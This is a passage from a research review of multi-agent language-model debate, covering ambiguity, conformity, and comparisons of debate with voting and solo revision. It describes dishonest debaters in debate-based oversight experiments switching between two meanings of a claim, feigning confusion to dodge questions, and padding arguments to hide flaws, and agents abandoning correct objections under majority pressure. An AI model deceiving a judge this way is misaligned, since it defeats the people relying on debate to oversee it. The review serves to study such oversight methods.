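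The evidence that agents drift towards "irrelevant" is stronger than the evidence that extra rounds cause the drift. With four Llama agents instead of two, the share of relevant passages recognised in settled cases fell from 98.4% to 91.4%. With more random sampling, it fell to about 92%. The drift may occur because an agent arguing for "irrelevant" needs to find only one gap in the support. Ban and colleagues also use "ambiguous" for cases that remain difficult, some of which may have a single correct reading.

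Sending unresolved cases to people avoids forcing the agents to agree. Crowdworkers who read the agents' arguments reached a balanced accuracy of 92.0% on such cases, compared with 87.3% for those who did not. But the crowdworkers still had to label each case "relevant" or "irrelevant", even when it really had two readings.

### Changing the meaning during an argument

An agent can deliberately exploit ambiguity to win a debate. In late 2019, researchers at OpenAI tested the kind of debate Irving and colleagues had proposed, with people as debaters and judges. Most of the questions were short but tricky physics problems. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one.

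The dishonest debaters often relied on a claim with two meanings, one true and one false, where only the false one supported their argument. They defended the true meaning when the opponent attacked the claim itself, and switched to the false one when the opponent attacked the conclusion drawn from it.

The team illustrated this with prime numbers. A debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater argues that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. The first count includes 5. The second is correct only if "between 5 and 10" also includes 5, and then the total counts 5 twice.

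| Reading of "between 5 and 10" | Are there two primes in this range? | Can the two counts be added? |
|---|---|---|
| Includes 5 | Yes, 5 and 7 | No, because 5 counts twice |
| Excludes 5 | No, only 7 | Yes |

The argument fails under both readings, but a debater can answer the objection to one by switching to the other. Holding one reading fixed through the whole argument exposes the mistake.

This was harder with physics problems. In one about an iceberg containing an air bubble, "the iceberg's displacement" could mean the water pushed aside by the ice and the air together or by the ice alone. The debaters had about 250 characters to explain such terms to a judge who did not know the subject. The judge could not rule against anyone who used an ambiguous phrase, because the honest debater's short statements were ambiguous too.

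The team's solution was a form of cross-examination. A program can save a copy of a language-model debater when it makes a claim. The opponent can later ask this copy what the claim meant and quote the answer to the judge. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is under attack, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning. In the prime example, the dishonest debater said the range excluded 5, so the opponent attacked the count of two. If the debater had included 5, the opponent would have attacked the addition. These questions commit a debater to one meaning, whereas the examiner in the experiments of Cohen and colleagues looked for conflicting facts.

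In theory, cross-examination extends what ideal debaters with unlimited computing power can prove to a judge from PSPACE to NEXP, which most theorists believe is a larger class. The practical support came from individual examples, not from a measured comparison of debates with and without cross-examination. The team also found that cross-examination did not stop another dishonest method, building an argument so long that neither side could locate the flaw.

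### Defining terms, asking questions and giving conditional answers

One remedy is to agree on definitions before the debate. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) describes a system in which agents define their terms and each definition has a strength. No assumption or piece of evidence can be stronger than the definitions it uses, so if a definition of "active" falls to 0.4, an assumption that relies on it can be no stronger than 0.4. This gives agents a reason to define their terms carefully and to attack weak definitions. But agents can agree on a definition that the person asking never intended, and they may not know in advance which words will matter, just as few people would think to define "between" before counting primes.

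Asking the person who posed the question what they meant avoids the risk of agents agreeing on a wrong definition. In later debates, the OpenAI team appointed someone to answer questions about the wording of each physics problem. This person did not see the debate or the correct answer, so they could not favour the reading that suited one side.

Agents must notice that an instruction is ambiguous before they can ask about it. Davila, Colan and Hasegawa (2025), in *Beyond Single Models*, tested this with robot instructions, such as one to put "a few" red blocks on a bowl when there are three. A leading agent either declared the instruction clear or proposed a question. Two other agents then agreed or objected, and the leader could revise its proposal for up to five rounds. The three models were small, and each took a turn as leader.

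| Leading model | Ambiguities recognised alone | Ambiguities recognised in debate |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 28.3% | 76.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.3% | 40.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.0% | 48.3% |

No debate did better than Gemma alone. Mistral's large gain may have come mainly from having Gemma as one of the two agents that could object. When Gemma led, it needed agreement from two models that rarely detected ambiguities, and a third of those debates ended without consensus.

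These results are weak evidence that debate helps agents decide when to ask a question. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 60 instructions, all meant to be ambiguous, so an agent that asked a question every time would not have been penalized. Some instructions also had only one sensible reading. For example, "crimson block" can only mean a red one when the other blocks are yellow and green. Davila and colleagues also report that 88% to 95% of agreed outcomes were right, which is too high to be consistent with the totals in the table.

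If nobody is available to clarify what a word means, an agent can give a conditional answer, such as "Yes if 'active' means visiting, no if it means borrowing." The debate's rules have to permit this, and some do not. The prompt in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) forbids debaters to concede or abandon their assigned statement.

Agents could also use conditional answers to avoid difficult questions. Dishonest debaters in the OpenAI experiments sometimes pretended not to understand a question or complained that it was too vague. An agent that replies "it depends" should therefore have to state each reading of the question and the answer that follows from it. An experimenter can then check each reading and its answer separately, and reject the reply if all the readings lead to the same answer.

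## How agents come to agree, and how agreement spreads errors

Agents can end a debate in agreement without having settled any question of fact, logic or wording. Suppose agent B changes its date for the opening of the Suez Canal from 1859 to 1869. It could have done so for any of four reasons:

- It read that digging began in 1859 and noticed that the question asked about the opening.
- It saw that most of the other agents had answered 1869.
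- It gave way to an agent that sounded certain or pressed for agreement.
- It would have changed its answer on a second attempt anyway.

Giving way to a majority or to a confident tone is conformity.

An agent's explanation for changing its answer is weak evidence of why it changed. Batra and colleagues took replies in which an agent had changed its answer, removed the reasoning, and made the model answer immediately. With Qwen3.5-9B, the immediate answer matched the changed answer in 65.4% of cases from debate, compared with 22.3% from solo revision. Two other models showed smaller gaps in the same direction. Agents in debate had often settled on a new answer after reading the other agents' replies, before writing their own reasoning.

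### Telling the reasons apart

An experimenter can separate the reasons by starting from the same round 0 answers and varying what the agents read before they revise.

| What the agent reads besides the question | What a change can reflect |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | Reconsideration |
| The others' answers | Reconsideration or the sight of a majority |
| The others' answers and reasons | Either of these, or an argument |
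| The same reasons with a different tone or a different description of their source | A difference between versions reflects the tone or the source |

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the first three versions with five GPT-4o agents on MMLU-Pro. The agents disagreed on 1,040 questions, giving 5,200 answers to track. The table groups the changed answers by the least information that was enough to change them.

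| Least information that produced a change | Answers | Corrections | Corruptions | Failed revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None from other agents | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| The others' answers | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| The others' answers and reasons | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |

More than a third of the answers (37%) changed with no influence from other agents, so counting every change during a debate as conformity would greatly overstate it. The rows still overlap somewhat, because GPT-4o's answers vary from one attempt to the next. An agent that kept its answer in one solo attempt might have changed it in another, so the other agents probably didn't cause some of the 960 changes. The wording of the prompt also affects how often answers change. In a separate test, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider.

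Hao and colleagues also compared how readily agents adopted right and wrong answers, adjusting for how many others supported the agent's own answer. Agents that saw only answers adopted a right one in 33.1% of cases and a wrong one in 24.4%. When they also saw reasons, the rates were 40.4% and 32.1%. The agents had some ability to recognise a right answer, but seeing reasons increased their adoption of right and wrong answers by about the same amount.

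### Unanimity after one round

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven agents, each a model from a different company, judge whether 600 short programs were correct. The right verdicts came from running each program against a full set of tests. In round 0, each agent judged alone. In three later rounds, it read the other six agents' latest verdicts, in random order and without names, with up to 400 characters of reasoning from each.

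The figures below cover the 291 programs for which every agent gave a readable verdict in every round.

| Round | Unanimous votes | Majority right | Verdicts changed since last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.5% | 91.8% | n/a |
| 1 | 95.2% | 92.4% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 98.6% | 92.4% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 92.4% | 0.1% |

The share of unanimous votes rose by almost 56 percentage points in a single round, while accuracy rose by less than one point, or two programs. In round 0 the majority was wrong about 24 programs, and at least one agent dissented on 16 of them. By round 3 it was wrong about 22, all by unanimous vote. A user who sent only disputed programs to a human reviewer would have caught two-thirds of the errors before the debate and none after it.

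Shu also tested whether an outside check could still correct a wrong vote. The check ran each program on a fifth of its tests, and its result replaced one agent's verdict. With seven votes, replacing one can change the outcome only when the split is 4 to 3. Of the 2,037 possible replacements, 8 changed the outcome before the debate, all for the better, and none did after one round.

In a slightly larger set of 323 programs, 96.3% of the changes in round 1 went towards the majority the agent had been shown (260 of 270, excluding ties). One agent had found a real bug but withdrew its objection, writing that "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation".

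The 96.3% figure doesn't prove that the majority caused the changes. There were only two possible verdicts, and the majority was usually right, so an agent that spotted its own mistake would normally have joined the majority anyway. The published counts imply that most changes were corrections. When a majority of the seven agents is wrong, at most three are right and could switch to the wrong verdict, so no more than about 50 verdicts can have changed from right to wrong over the three rounds. At least 170 must have changed from wrong to right. The vote's accuracy barely improved because the majority had already outvoted most of the agents that then corrected themselves.

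### Solo revision and random verdicts

To find out what produced the agreement, Shu repeated round 1 with different information. All five figures below come from the same 280 programs.

| What the agents read | Unanimous votes |
|---|---|
| Round 0, before any revision | 43.2% |
| Random verdicts with stock justifications | 78.2% |
| Nothing from other agents, only a request for a careful second look | 83.6% |
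| The others' real verdicts, without reasons | 89.6% |
| The others' real verdicts and reasons | 93.9% |

Unanimity rose by 51 points in the full debate, and solo revision accounts for about 40 of them. Agents that could not see the majority must mostly have moved towards it anyway. Showing them the real verdicts added about six points, and showing the reasons added another four. Longer arguments might have added more, since each agent saw only a short excerpt from the others.

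The random verdicts are harder to interpret. Shu reports that 89.5% of the changes in this condition followed the random majority and concludes that agents follow whatever verdicts they are shown. But each random verdict had an 82% chance of being "correct", to match the real ones, so about 92% of the sets of six have a majority for "correct" and only about 1% have one for "incorrect". The rest are ties. A general tendency to switch from "incorrect" to "correct" on a second look would give almost the same result. A better test would use random verdicts that are equally likely to be "correct" or "incorrect".

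The models differed widely in how often they changed their verdicts, from 0.7% for GLM-5-Turbo to 26.1% for Doubao-Seed-1.6. Their ranking was almost the same with random verdicts as with real ones. This could reflect a stable tendency either to conform or to revise regardless of what the others say.

### The contested cases that dropped out

Shu removed a program from all later rounds if even one agent's verdict was unreadable, which left 323 of the 600 programs after round 1. The removed programs were more contested than the rest. In round 0, the agents had split 4 to 3 on 31.1% of the 277 programs removed in round 1, compared with 3.7% of those that remained. The round 0 majority had been right about 70.8% of the removed programs and 92.0% of the others.

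The set of 291 programs therefore contains too many easy cases. Votes were already unanimous in round 0 for 39.5% of them, compared with 25.0% of all 600. Comparing all 600 programs in round 0 with those that remained in round 1 would have exaggerated the rise in unanimity by about 13 percentage points. The study provides little evidence about the hardest programs, for which a debate would matter most.

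One model, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in 256 of the 277 losses, so unreadable answers may not be a general sign of disagreement. Among the other six models, unanimity still rose from 55.4% to 95.3% in one round. In a smaller test on mathematics problems, unanimity also rose, from 73.8% to 97.2%, and the number of unanimous wrong answers increased from one to seven.

### Confidence, reputation and tone

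In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated questions about cause and effect and stated how sure they were. Both were more easily persuaded by confident opponents, perhaps because of the stated confidence or because those opponents made better arguments. The debates also corrected 577 wrong answers that the first speaker had given with more than 90% confidence.

Batra and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the argument the same and changing only the description of its source. In three small models, describing the other agent as having a strong rather than a poor record on similar questions multiplied the odds that the model chose that agent's answer over its own by about 1.8, 2.4 and 6.7. Calling the other agent a professor rather than an ordinary member of the public multiplied the odds by only 1.1, 1.0 and 2.2. The records were invented, though deferring to a real record of success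 would be sensible.

An agreeable tone can also change what agents say without changing their answers. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had groups of two or three recent models, including the GPT-5.6 family, discuss 50 opinion questions. Agents reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 71% to 96% of replies under friendly instructions, compared with 10% to 19% under hostile ones. Yet their first and last choices were the same in at least 92% of comparisons in every group. Polite agreement is therefore a poor measure of persuasion. Because the questions have no right answers, the study can't show whether tone leads agents to correct wrong answers or abandon right ones.

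An agent can also state the majority's answer without fully abandoning its own reasoning. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked models questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands. Three scripted agents all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. Models that had answered correctly alone switched to the wrong answer 8% to 90% of the time, depending on the model.

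Ni and Zou then examined the models' internal activity as they gave their second answer. In three of the four models, agents that had given in still showed traces of the original intermediate step (Spain, in this example) much more often than traces of an unrelated one. These traces suggest that some agents repeated the majority's answer without adopting the premise behind it, though they don't prove that the agents held a private belief.

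Seeing its own earlier answer can keep an agent from adopting the majority's. When Ni and Zou hid that earlier answer from Qwen3.5-4B, the model went along with the majority 89% of the time, compared with 8% when the answer was visible.

### Mixed teams of strong and weak models

Conformity is riskier when some agents are much weaker than others. Wynn and colleagues combined GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B in teams of three and tested them on 100 questions each from the benchmarks CommonSenseQA (everyday knowledge), MMLU and GSM8K. They measured the accuracy of the majority vote before and after two rounds of debate, averaged over five runs.

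| Team | CommonSenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT | 75.6% to 74.8% | 81.4% to 82.2% | 94.0% to 94.4% |
| 3 Llama | 63.0% to 58.6% | 61.6% to 57.8% | 87.6% to 84.2% |
| 3 Mistral | 44.4% to 39.4% | 33.6% to 24.4% | 43.6% to 46.4% |
| 2 GPT, 1 Llama | 74.8% to 74.0% | 82.6% to 81.0% | 93.6% to 94.6% |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | 66.2% to 64.4% | 65.0% to 68.0% | 88.4% to 92.8% |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 74.6% to 72.4% | 82.8% to 80.8% | 93.4% to 93.0% |
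| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | 62.4% to 59.4% | 65.8% to 58.8% | 90.2% to 87.8% |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2% to 50.2% | 51.8% to 43.6% | 82.6% to 75.8% |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4% to 46.8% | 40.0% to 28.0% | 61.0% to 64.8% |
| 1 of each | 66.6% to 65.4% | 57.8% to 63.4% | 86.8% to 90.2% |

Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on CommonSenseQA. Many of the differences are too small to be reliable, since the standard errors are mostly between one and four points. The larger losses occurred in teams that included a Mistral model, the weakest of the three on every benchmark. All three are small models from 2023 and 2024, so the size of the losses is weak evidence about current models.

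Corruptions outnumbered corrections overall and became more common in the second round. The fewer other agents shared an agent's right answer, the more likely it was to give that answer up. Conformity would produce this pattern, but so would difficult questions. On a difficult question, an agent that is alone with the right answer may have guessed it, and might get it wrong on a second attempt. Wynn and colleagues did not have agents revise their answers alone, so they could not separate the two explanations.

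When the prompt promised agents a reward for right answers and told them to maximise it, corruptions did not fall noticeably, and in many cases they rose.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, measured how often agents that are wrong persuade one that is right. Three copies of the small model Qwen3-4B judged whether answers to test questions were correct, then criticised one another's verdicts for up to five rounds. In 35% to 40% of the cases where the copies initially disagreed, wrong reasoning from the others swayed an agent that had been right. The researchers blame the instruction to criticise, which can leave one right agent facing two opposing arguments. When that happens, the majority is already wrong, so the agent's change of mind does not alter the vote, but it removes the disagreement that was the only sign of a problem.

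Adding different models did not help. The best mixed team that Laddha and colleagues tested under the same conditions scored 84.5%, while Qwen3-4B, its strongest member, scored 87.8% alone.

### Why similar agents converge

Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024), offer a mathematical explanation for convergence. They assume that an agent infers an underlying idea from the question and the other responses, and then writes an answer that depends only on this idea and on the model itself. If x is the question, θ an idea and z(1), …, z(n) the responses, the agent weighs each idea as follows:

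P(θ | x, z(1), …, z(n)) ∝ P(θ) × P(x | θ) × P(z(1) | θ) × … × P(z(n) | θ)

The first two factors on the right describe what the agent would infer alone. Each response adds another factor, so an idea that several agents express gains weight with every repetition. Suppose an agent working alone favours the correct idea by 10 to 1, and each wrong response is twice as likely under the wrong idea as under the correct one. Three wrong responses reduce the odds to 10 to 8. A fourth makes them 10 to 16, so the agent now favours the wrong idea.

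Estornell and Liu prove three results from this model:

- As the number of identical agents grows without limit, the probability that their favoured idea stays the same from one round to the next approaches 1.
- As the number of responses that share an idea grows without limit, that idea alone determines the next answers.
- The more agents share a misconception, the lower the expected accuracy at the end of the debate.

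The formula treats every response as new evidence, which is a mistake when copies of one model repeat the same error. The results describe how such agents would behave, not how they ought to reason. Two of them hold only in the limit of very many agents, so they don't predict how often three agents will converge. The first two results don't require the majority to be wrong.

To test the idea, Estornell and Liu showed four older models 11 responses and varied how many of the responses gave a randomly chosen answer. The more responses gave that answer, the more likely the models were to repeat it. Majorities had a similar influence in the logic puzzles described earlier.

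Agents that converge also provide less evidence than their number suggests. Batra and colleagues measured this with a formula for the effective number of independent voters among three agents:

effective voters = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the agents being right. Three agents count as three effective voters if they are right or wrong independently (ρ = 0), and as only one if they are always right or wrong together (ρ = 1). On questions that initially divided them, three agents amounted to between 1.02 and 1.07 effective voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with between 1.70 and 2.10 after twelve rounds of solo revision.

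### When following the majority helps

Agreement is useful when the majority is usually right. Take the earlier example of three agents that err independently and are each right 70% of the time, and suppose the questions are yes-or-no. If every agent then adopts the majority answer without reading any reasons, the results are:

| | Before copying | After copying |
|---|---|---|
| Average agent right | 70.0% | 78.4% |
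| Majority right | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| All three wrong | 2.7% | 21.6% |

Copying corrects one agent's answer on 44.1% of the questions and makes a correct answer wrong on 18.9%. The average agent's accuracy rises by 8.4 points, so the round passes the break-even test for individual answers. The majority vote is only as accurate as before, because copying adds no new information, but unanimous errors become eight times as common. If each agent were right only 40% of the time, copying would lower the average agent's accuracy to 35.2%.

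Real agents copy less blindly, joining a majority more often when it is right. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) reports that in ordinary debates among Qwen3-8B agents on four benchmarks, wrong minorities joined a right majority 65% to 79% of the time, while right minorities joined a wrong one 23% to 51% of the time.

Hao and colleagues showed a GPT-4o agent four other answers and varied how many were right. The agent's accuracy was 5.6% when none of the four was right, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. Among agents in their main experiment that started with a wrong answer and kept it when revising alone, 49% had no other agent with the right answer to learn from, and only 11% faced a majority that was right.

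## Whether debate does better than voting or a second attempt

Debate usually scores higher than a single answer from the same model, but taking a vote on the agents' first answers, or having one agent revise its own answer, might have raised accuracy just as much. The gain alone therefore doesn't show that the agents corrected errors by reading one another's answers.

A fair test therefore compares debate with both voting and solo revision, using the same models, equally good instructions and the same amount of computation. Suppose agents answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and they err independently. In the table, the voting figures follow from these assumptions, and the figures for solo revision and debate are invented.

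| Procedure | Answers generated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1 | 70.0% |
| Vote of three | 3 | 78.4% |
| Three agents revise alone twice, then vote | 9 | 83.0% |
| Three agents debate for two rounds, then vote | 9 | 85.0% |
| Vote of nine | 9 | 90.1% |

Debate scores 15 points higher than a single answer, but only 2 of those points come from agents reading each other's answers, and a vote among nine answers scores higher still. Real answers from one model are not independent, so larger votes gain less than in this example, and an experimenter has to measure the actual gain. Comparing methods by the number of answers also favors debate, because its prompts are longer. A stricter test compares them by the number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

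### Debate against a larger vote

Huang, Chen and colleagues were early to make this objection, in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). They repeated Du and colleagues' procedure with the same prompts and three copies of an early ChatGPT model, but used all 1,319 GSM8K test problems instead of 100.

| Answers generated | Vote without debate | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.7% | n/a |
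| 3 | 82.5% | n/a |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% (one round) |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% (two rounds) |

Compared with the vote of three, two rounds of debate gained about 7 problems. Six more independent answers gained about 75.

Huang and colleagues also explain that earlier studies found large gains from solo revision because a program used the answer key to stop the model once it was right. With this help, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, which offers five options per question. Up to two random guesses among the untried options would have raised it to 87.9%. Without the key, its accuracy fell to 38.1% after one revision.

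Unequal instructions can also produce a false gain. In one writing task, the model was given 20 to 30 words to use, but only the feedback prompt made clear that all of them were required. Revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

### The argument that debate changes nothing on average

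Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, offer a mathematical reason to expect no gain from the exchange itself. Their argument has three premises:

1. An agent gives each possible answer a weight and picks answers at random in proportion to the weights.
2. After reading n answers, its own included, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for each time that answer appears.
3. The agents it reads are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition.

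Let W be the sum of an agent's weights and p its chance of being right, so that the right answer has weight pW. Of the n answers it reads, pn are right on average. Its expected chance of being right in the next round is therefore

(pW + pn) / (W + n) = p

Suppose the agent gives the right answer weight 6 and the wrong one weight 4, so its chance of answering correctly is 0.6. It then reads five answers. On average three are right, which leaves the chance at (6 + 3) / (10 + 5) = 0.6. In one debate four might be right, which raises the chance to 0.67, and in another only one, which lowers it to 0.47. These changes cancel out over many debates. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale.

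The exchange can even make the vote slightly less accurate. A vote among five such agents is right 68.3% of the time before the exchange and 67.5% after it, because all five have read the same answers and shifted in the same direction.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them, so a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one. Hao and colleagues' GPT-4o agents adopted right answers somewhat more readily than wrong ones, and under this model any such preference raises expected accuracy. The proof describes debates in which arguments have no effect, and experiments are needed to tell whether real debates are like that.

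Choi and colleagues compared debate with voting, using five copies of a model on seven benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 72.1% for one agent, 76.9% for a vote on the first answers and 73.8% for the best form of debate. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%. The vote needed 5 answers per question, and the two-round debates needed 15.

With Qwen, voting's lead in the average came entirely from one set of 100 arithmetic questions, on which voting scored 99% and debate 76%. Across the other six benchmarks, the two methods scored almost the same. With Llama, voting did better than debate on six of the seven benchmarks.

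The claim that accuracy stays flat also fits the data less well than Choi and colleagues suggest. Over five rounds, the average Qwen agent fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. Their series seems to begin after the first exchange, since the average for arithmetic is 54.0% in round 1, while single Qwen agents scored 81.4%. That fall of 27 points in one round is too large to be random movement around a constant average.

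The method used to extract agents' final answers can change whether debate or voting scores higher. Choi and colleagues told agents to put their final answer in a fixed form, and voting beat debate on GSM8K by 94.0% to 88.7%. With the extraction method of Du and colleagues, debate won by 75.3% to 67.0%. Some of debate's gains in early studies may therefore have come from agents writing answers in later rounds that the program could read more easily.

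Choi and colleagues then changed the rules to protect right answers. In one version, an agent whose answer matched the majority kept it. In another, agents adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. Both raised Qwen's average from about 73% to 76% in two-round debates, but this was still just below the plain vote.

### Debate against solo revision

*The Cost of Consensus* tested ten copies each of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B. Each agent answered every problem three times, once independently and twice after revision. In debate, each agent read the other nine agents' answers and shortened versions of their reasoning before revising. In solo revision, each agent saw only its own previous answer. In the third procedure, agents read reasoning about unrelated problems. All three procedures produced 30 answers per problem and ended in a vote.

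These are the results on GSM-Hard, a set of school word problems with unusually large numbers:

| Model | One answer | Debate | Solo revision | Unrelated reasoning | Tokens, debate and solo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% | 18,240 and 5,396 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% | 23,816 and 10,707 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% | 17,809 and 5,335 |

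Debate more than doubled Qwen's accuracy compared with a single answer, but having Qwen revise its answer alone improved accuracy more, at less than a third of the cost. Even reading about unrelated problems helped Qwen more than reading relevant arguments. For Llama, the difference between debate and solo revision was small and could be due to chance.

Comparing debate only with voting would not have shown that solo revision did better. At least one of Qwen's ten first answers was right on only 39.7% of the problems, so a vote on those answers could not have scored higher. Debate scored 19 points above that maximum. The instructions may explain part of the gain, because the first prompt limited the solution to four lines and the revision prompts did not repeat the limit.

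Ministral lost more right answers than any other model. The researchers ran 100 problems three times, for a total of 300 cases. Solo revision solved 100 cases that debate missed, and debate solved 17 that solo revision missed. In 96 of the 100 cases that only solo revision solved, at least one agent had been right before the debate. In 56 of them, a majority had been right, so an immediate vote would have solved those 56.

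The 96 cases overstate how often debate loses a right answer. Debate and solo revision started from the same first answers, so the cases that solo revision solved probably had some right answers at the start. Among all 238 cases that Ministral's debates got wrong, only about half had a right answer at the start.

The Ministral results also show how a length limit can distort such a test. On a set of hard multiple-choice questions, a limit of 350 tokens per answer cut off so many replies that 82% were unreadable by the end of the debate, and solo revision beat debate by 26 points. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the lead shrank to 3 points.

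These models are small, but the larger Qwen2.5-32B also scored lower on GSM-Hard with debate (58.6%) than with solo revision (63.0%).

### Different rules and different models

Chen, Niu and colleagues reply in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) that the usual rules give agents the wrong goal. Agents in a competitive debate may exaggerate or invent evidence to win, while agents in a debate that aims for consensus drop disagreements that the judge needs to see.

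An alternative, ColMAD, asks two agents to add what the other has missed and to accept the other's correct points. They debate only if their first verdicts differ. A program checks that quotations match the source exactly, and each agent lists possible weaknesses in its own claims. One of the two models then acts as judge.

Chen and colleagues also prove that collaborative debate is at least as good as the other two kinds. The proof assumes that collaborating agents try to give the judge information about the right answer, and this assumption contains most of the conclusion. Prompting agents to behave this way does not guarantee that they will.

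The experiments are more informative. Pairs of different models looked for mistakes in GPT-4's responses. The scores below are F2 scores averaged over ten runs. F2 is like F1 but penalises missed mistakes more than false alarms. In each pair, the model named first was also the judge.

| Pair | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus | ColMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
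| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

ColMAD did best in every pair, but pairing GPT-4o-mini with the much weaker Mistral Small produced a lower score than GPT-4o-mini reached alone. In a separate single run with GPT-4o-mini and Llama, ColMAD beat the better model by 4.1 points on F2 but only 1.4 on F1, so much of the gain depends on how heavily the metric weights missed mistakes.

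Chen and colleagues also matched the token budgets. At about 14,700 tokens per response, ColMAD beat a vote among 14 answers from either model alone. It also beat a vote among 28 answers drawn from both models, which levelled off at an F2 of about 82. The comparison with the mixed vote matters most, because that vote used the same models as ColMAD without any exchange between them.

This is better evidence for debate than a win over a single answer, but the comparison with voting does not isolate the effect of reading another model's argument. ColMAD focused on disputed cases, and a vote could do the same by drawing extra answers only where the first ones differ. A single model could also check its quotations and list its own weaknesses.

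ColMAD's advantage was small or absent in mathematics. With 16 model calls per problem, a pair of small models scored 90.6% on GSM8K, compared with 90.8% for the better model alone. On 30 problems from the AIME contest, the pair solved 6 and the better model solved 4.

Different models can also divide the work. In *WISE* (Cherian, Doyle and colleagues, 2025), some models solve puzzles that combine pictures and text, while others grade the solutions and give feedback. The system estimates how error-prone each model is from the pattern of answers and grades, and weights the results accordingly. Cherian and colleagues report gains of 2% to 7% over other debate and aggregation methods. Some of the gain comes from the weighting, which could also be applied to votes without any debate.

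### Confidence as a weight

A vote could give more weight to confident answers if those answers were more likely to be correct. The agents' raw confidence ratings need calibration first, so that about 80% of answers rated 80% are correct. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes a comparison in which weighting votes by calibrated confidence did slightly better than weighting them by raw confidence or counting them equally.

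Confidence ratings from small models are of little use to such a system. *The Cost of Consensus* reports that between 78.5% and 95.6% of first-round confidence ratings were exactly 100, depending on the model, and that the ratings barely correlated with correctness. Calibration can lower the weight of a model that is often wrong at 100, but it cannot separate right answers from wrong ones when copies of that model all report 100.

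Debate made the confidence ratings even less useful. On the multiple-choice questions, Qwen's average confidence was 4.2 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones after solo revision, but only 1.4 points higher after debate.

### Models that argue with themselves

Many current models reason at length before they answer, and their reasoning often resembles a debate. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) compared two reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families on 8,262 problems. After they controlled for length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was about 35 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3's to include a question and its answer, and 21 points more likely to include a shift to another point of view.

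To test whether this matters, the researchers found an internal feature of a smaller DeepSeek-R1 model that becomes active at expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". They then had the model attempt 1,024 number puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. Strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and weakening it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

The experiment shows that the feature affects reasoning, but not that it does so through an inner debate. Strengthening randomly chosen conversational features helped only about 4 points more than strengthening non-conversational ones, so conversation in general cannot explain the 28-point gain. The surprise feature also made the model check its results far more often. It may act much like the word "Wait", which removed most of the blind spot for planted errors in Tsui's experiments.

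Training can encourage this style of reasoning. When Kim, Lai and colleagues rewarded a small Qwen model only for right answers in a readable format, it began to question itself and contrast approaches. They also had small models imitate worked solutions, written as either dialogues or monologues, before this kind of training. After 150 training steps, Llama 3.2 3B reached 40% accuracy with dialogues and about 18% with monologues. For Qwen, dialogues mainly sped up learning, and a model without such preparation eventually caught up. In all these cases, one model learned to write both sides, unlike when separate agents are trained to debate one another.

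An external debate can still offer advantages that inner dialogue cannot. A second agent starts without the first one's mistake in its context, and it may have different training or documents. Copies of one model with the same prompt provide only the independent start, which a vote can use without any exchange. The case for debate among reasoning models therefore rests mainly on differences in the agents' training or documents.

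The evidence is thin and mixed. In single runs by Chen and colleagues, adding DeepSeek-R1 as a partner raised Llama 3.1 70B's F2 score from 81.7 to 84.7 but left GPT-4o-mini's at about 82.

### When debate can win

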